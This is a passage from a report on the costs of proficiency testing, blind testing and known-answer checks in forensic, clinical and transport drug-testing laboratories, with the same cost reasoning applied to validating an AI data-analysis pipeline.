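One commenter objected that no study or other evidence had shown that proficiency testing reduces testing errors. CMS and CDC agreed that its benefits are hard to quantify, and they could not put a value on them. The choice of three rounds is a judgement, because nobody has estimated the harm that a poor laboratory does in four extra months.

### Known samples as a share of a run

What a laboratory spends on quality control (QC) samples depends on how much of each run they take up. The minimum numbers in ICH M10 give a rough idea. A run with 60 study samples needs at least six QC samples, six calibration standards, a blank and a zero sample. These 14 make up 19% of the 74 samples in the run, with the QC samples alone accounting for 8%. In a run with 240 study samples, the minimum is 20 out of 260, or 8% of the run, and the QC samples alone account for 5% of the run.

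Incurred sample reanalysis adds about 7% in a study with 3,000 samples. These percentages are shares of the measurements. The shares of the budget may differ because a laboratory also pays for reference materials and for staff to review the results.

### Why few forensic laboratories test blind

Blind tests need more preparation than declared ones. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) report in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* that 98% of US forensic laboratories did some kind of proficiency testing in 2014, but only 10% did blind testing, down from more than 20% in 2002. Blind testing was more common in federal laboratories (39%) than in state, county and city ones (5% to 8%).

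In 2018, managers from seven forensic laboratory systems met in Pittsburgh to discuss the obstacles. Mejia and colleagues group them into three kinds:

- **Making the test.** The evidence and the paperwork both have to look real, and laboratories would have to pay for blind tests on top of the declared tests they already buy.
- **Managing it.** A police force has to submit the case without anyone warning the analysts. This is harder for a laboratory such as Allegheny County's, which serves more than 100 law enforcement agencies. Quality staff also need to track the case in a computer system that may have no way to hide a label from analysts, and to stop the result from going out as a real one.
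- **Culture.** Some forensic examiners have long claimed never to make errors, and a court may order a laboratory to disclose a bad test result.

A company testing its own AI pipeline avoids some of these problems. It can easily keep a hidden list of planted tables, and there are no police contacts who could reveal which tables are tests. But the managers who approve the tests may still dislike paying for evidence of their own system's mistakes.

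### Materials and staff in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center is a useful example because it published its spending on supplies. The table compares the approximate 2018 figures from Hundl and colleagues with what the Center paid for declared tests, typically one per analyst.

| Work | Supplies for blind tests | Declared tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs in blood and urine | $28,901 | $1,765 |
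| Firearms | $0 | $2,245 |
| Seized drugs | $165 | $3,060 |
| DNA and body fluids | $0 | $8,262 |
| Fingerprints | $20 | $6,060 |
| Phones, audio and video | $599 | $6,615 |
| Other supplies | $334 | – |
| Total | $30,019 | $28,007 |

The Center spent nearly all its money for blind tests on blood with a known alcohol content. The first 400 tubes, bought in 2015, cost about $16,000, or $40 each. The Center later changed its police kits from two tubes to three, which raised the cost of each disguised case by half. Other materials were almost free because the Center made them itself or got them from the police.

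The Center's chief executive estimated at the Pittsburgh meeting that the Center spent as much on blind testing as on declared testing. The supply figures are consistent with this but exclude staff. Five people worked on the program alongside their other duties. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time employees to run such a program, but they give no personnel cost. At $54.72 an hour, the rate CMS and CDC use for a laboratory technologist with overhead, two people working 2,080 hours a year would cost about $228,000. Spread over the Center's 2018 goal of 71 cases a month, that is $267 per case, compared with about $35 for supplies.

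Mejia and colleagues suggest that laboratories form a consortium to buy materials together and share a bank of test evidence. This would reduce the smaller part of the cost, but each laboratory would still have to imitate its own police force's paperwork.

### The end of blind urine tests in US transport

The largest blind testing program in this account ended on 1 January 2018. US transport companies must test pilots, truck drivers and other safety-critical staff for drugs. Until then, large employers and the firms that manage testing for smaller ones also had to send laboratories some urine specimens with known contents under invented donors' names. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) proposed ending this requirement because the burdens "may not be cost-beneficial". The department adopted the change in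 November 2017.

The department's main reason, given in its final rule (2017), was that the blind specimens had not revealed a single false positive in more than 25 years. It had already cut the required share of blind specimens from 3% of tests to 1% without any known harm. Laboratories also faced regular inspections and quarterly proficiency tests, and an employee who disputed a positive result could have a second portion of the same specimen tested.

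The department first estimated the saving at $3.15 million a year, by taking 1% of 6.3 million tests at $50 each. A commenter pointed out that this figure ignored the exemption for employers with fewer than 2,000 covered staff and the limit of 50 blind specimens per quarter. The revised estimate was $1,298,016 a year, which corresponds to about 26,000 blind specimens, or 21 cents for each of the 6.3 million tests.

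The evidence on false positives was strong. If employers reported every false positive, a single year without one would rule out a rate above about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence, even if only half of the 26,000 specimens contained no drugs.

The evidence on missed drugs was much weaker. Ten of the 25 comments on the proposal opposed it, and some objected that the department had presented no figures on false negatives. The department called the concern speculative because no commenter had supplied data, and added that any false negatives might come from badly made or expired blind specimens. But the blind specimens could have supplied the data if the department had collected the results. Mejia and colleagues cite two studies from the 1970s, of 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, in which laboratories missed more drugs in disguised samples than in declared ones. Methods have improved since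 then, so those rates may no longer apply.

The other safeguards do not fully close this gap. An employee with a false positive has good reason to ask for a second test, but one whose drug use the laboratory missed has no reason to report the error. The quarterly proficiency tests can reveal missed drugs, but laboratories may know they are being tested.

Commenters also criticised the timing, because laboratories were about to start testing for four more opioids. The department relied on an entry test, which required a laboratory to analyse three sets of proficiency samples before it could test for the new drugs. The samples were free, but the work would cost each laboratory $900 to $1,800. Such a test shows whether a laboratory can detect the drugs when it starts, but not whether it still does so in routine work.

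The decision was reasonable if the purpose was to protect employees from false accusations. But if the department also wanted to keep impaired drivers off the road, it gave up a cheap source of evidence before using it. A company that judges its AI pipeline by users' complaints can similarly miss errors, because a patient whose AUC is wrong but plausible has no reason to complain.

### Computing costs for an AI pipeline

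Koch reports that AI-run analyses in BixBench3, the benchmark based on 20 published biology studies, took an average of 6.8 hours and cost an average of $43 per attempt. The most expensive attempt took 24 hours and cost $525. The average cost per task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14, depending on the model.

Each of these tasks is the size of a whole research study. The example pipeline reads a table with seven concentrations, so its runs should cost far less. The last column of the cost table assumes $1 per run, which is probably more than a run would cost.

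| Check | Runs | Average BixBench3 price ($43) | Most expensive model ($129.14) | Example pipeline ($1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation to rule out a 5% error rate | 59 | $2,537 | $7,619 | $59 |
| Validation to rule out a 1% error rate | 299 | $12,857 | $38,613 | $299 |
| Six known-answer tasks beside 60 real ones | 6 | $258 | $775 | $6 |

The six known-answer tasks add 10% to the computing bill, whatever the price per run. Time is rarely a problem either, because a company can do the runs in parallel. Done one after another, 59 runs of 6.8 hours each would take almost 17 days.

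The budget should allow for the occasional run that costs ten times the average. If a run reaches any company spending limit before returning an answer, it should count as a failure, because a real analysis would also have ended without an answer.

Choosing a cheaper model can pay for much of the testing. Koch found that Kimi K3 scored only 0.01 below the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost 55% less. Running Kimi K3 twice on every task would cost 10% less than running GPT-5.6 Sol once. A second run would not reveal mistakes the model makes every time, so some of the saving is better spent on known-answer tasks.

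### The labour of making known answers

Koch's prices cover only the runs. Taking the answers from published papers avoided the expense of creating them, but a testing scheme needs new answers that no model has been exposed to.

Confirming answers to study-sized tasks is expensive. Suppose two experts solve each problem independently and each takes 20 to 40 hours, as OpenAI's reviewers estimated for GeneBench-Pro. At the $93.82 an hour that CMS and CDC use for managers, confirming one answer costs about $3,800 to $7,500. For 59 problems, the total is $221,000 to $443,000, compared with about $2,500 for the runs. Reviewers who can see the intended solution would work faster but would also be more likely to accept a wrong one.

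Tables for the example pipeline are much cheaper to confirm. If a simulator produces them and two experts each spend 15 minutes calculating the AUC with conventional software, each table costs $47 at the same hourly rate. The next table shows the cost of a year of checks for a company that analyses 4,800 patient tables in 80 jobs of 60.

| Check | Extra runs | Computing at $1 | New answers to confirm | Expert time |
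|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, repeated after two model updates | 177 | $177 | 177 | $8,300 |
| Six known tables in every job | 480 | $480 | 480 | $22,500 |
| Repeat analysis of 10% of real tables | 480 | $480 | 0 | – |
| Blind tests, 5% of real tables | 240 | $240 | 240 | $11,300 |
| Three PT rounds of 59 tables | 177 | $177 | Made by the organizer | See below |
| Total | 1,554 | $1,554 | 897 | $42,100 |

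The checks increase the number of runs by about a third, but expert time costs 27 times as much as the computing. The table leaves out the time needed to disguise the blind tests and investigate failures. If blind testing required two full-time employees, as Hundl and colleagues suggest for a forensic laboratory, their pay would exceed all the costs in the table.

The company can save the most on expert checks of the known tables in every job. These tables all come from the same simulator, so an expert who confirms one also tests the code that made the others. Checking one in ten would cut the cost of expert time for these tables from $22,500 to about $2,250. The company should still have an expert check every table with an unusual fault, because the simulator's answer is most likely to be wrong for those tables.

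### Sharing the cost of a round

An outside organizer can spread the cost of known answers over many participants. If a round costs F to prepare, each participant spends c on taking part, and there are n participants, then

cost per participant = F/n + c

For a 59-table round, expert confirmation costs $2,768. If the organizer also spends 80 hours designing the round, that adds $7,506 and brings F to about $10,300. Each participant spends $59 on computing and eight staff hours setting up the test and reviewing the grades, so c is about $810. For study-sized tasks, with 30 hours per expert and $43 per run, F is about $340,000 and c is about $3,300.

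| Participants | Example pipeline, cost each | Study-sized tasks, cost each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,100 | $343,000 |
| 10 | $1,800 | $37,300 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $10,100 |
| 200 | $900 | $5,000 |

Companies that share preparation costs can afford large tasks that almost none of them would prepare alone. For small tasks, adding participants beyond about 50 saves little, because each participant's own staff time is by then most of its cost. CLIA has reached this point. Eight programs serve about 36,000 laboratories, and CMS and CDC expected each program to spend only 30 to 35 hours adapting to the 2022 rule, which is about $4,000 per program, or around $1 per laboratory. The four to eight hours that each laboratory spends on its own procedures cannot be shared.

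Blind tests are also hard for companies to share, because a planted table has to look like part of each company's own requests. Companies could still share the simulator and a list of faults found in real data, and each add its own file names and formats.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a check is worth its price depends on how often faults occur, how reliably the check finds them, and how much harm they do if nobody notices. Let C be the cost of the check per job, p the chance that a new fault begins in a given job, d the chance that the check detects it, and H the extra harm if it goes undetected. The check pays for itself when

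p × d × H > C

so the break-even harm is

H = C / (p × d)

The six known tables in a job of 60 cost 6 × ($1 + $47), or about $288, if two experts confirm every one. The check will also sometimes stop a good pipeline, leading to an eight-hour investigation that costs $751. If the pipeline's normal error rate is 0.1%, at least one known table will be wrong in 0.6% of jobs, so these investigations add about $4 per job and bring C to $292. If experts confirm only one table in ten, C falls to about $39.

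Suppose a fault, such as misread units after a model update, affects every table. The check will almost certainly detect it, so d is about 1.

| A new fault begins in | Break-even harm, every table confirmed | Break-even harm, one in ten confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 20 | $5,800 | $770 |
| 1 job in 200 | $58,000 | $7,700 |
| 1 job in 2,000 | $580,000 | $77,000 |

Correcting a published report costs about $7,500 if it takes one employee two weeks. If one job in 200 has a fault, the cheaper version of the check roughly breaks even on this expense alone. The fully confirmed version is worthwhile only if an undetected fault would do more serious damage, such as leading doctors to give trial participants the wrong dose.

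H should include every job the fault affects before someone else finds it. If the only other check is a PT round every four months, about 27 jobs pass between rounds, and a fault will affect 13 of them on average. The break-even harm of $7,700 is then only about $600 per job.

The check is worth less against scattered mistakes. If the fault makes the pipeline wrong on a random 5% of tables, six known tables detect it in only 26% of jobs. At one fault in 200 jobs, the break-even harm for the cheaper check rises from $7,700 to about $29,000 if the check runs only once after the fault appears. But the check runs on every job, so the probability of finding the fault within ten jobs is 95%.

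The least certain number is p, which a company cannot know when it starts. It could begin with frequent checks and reduce them as the record grows, as the Transportation Department did when it cut its rate from 3% to 1%. But a new AI model may have different faults, so the company should return to the original frequency after an update.
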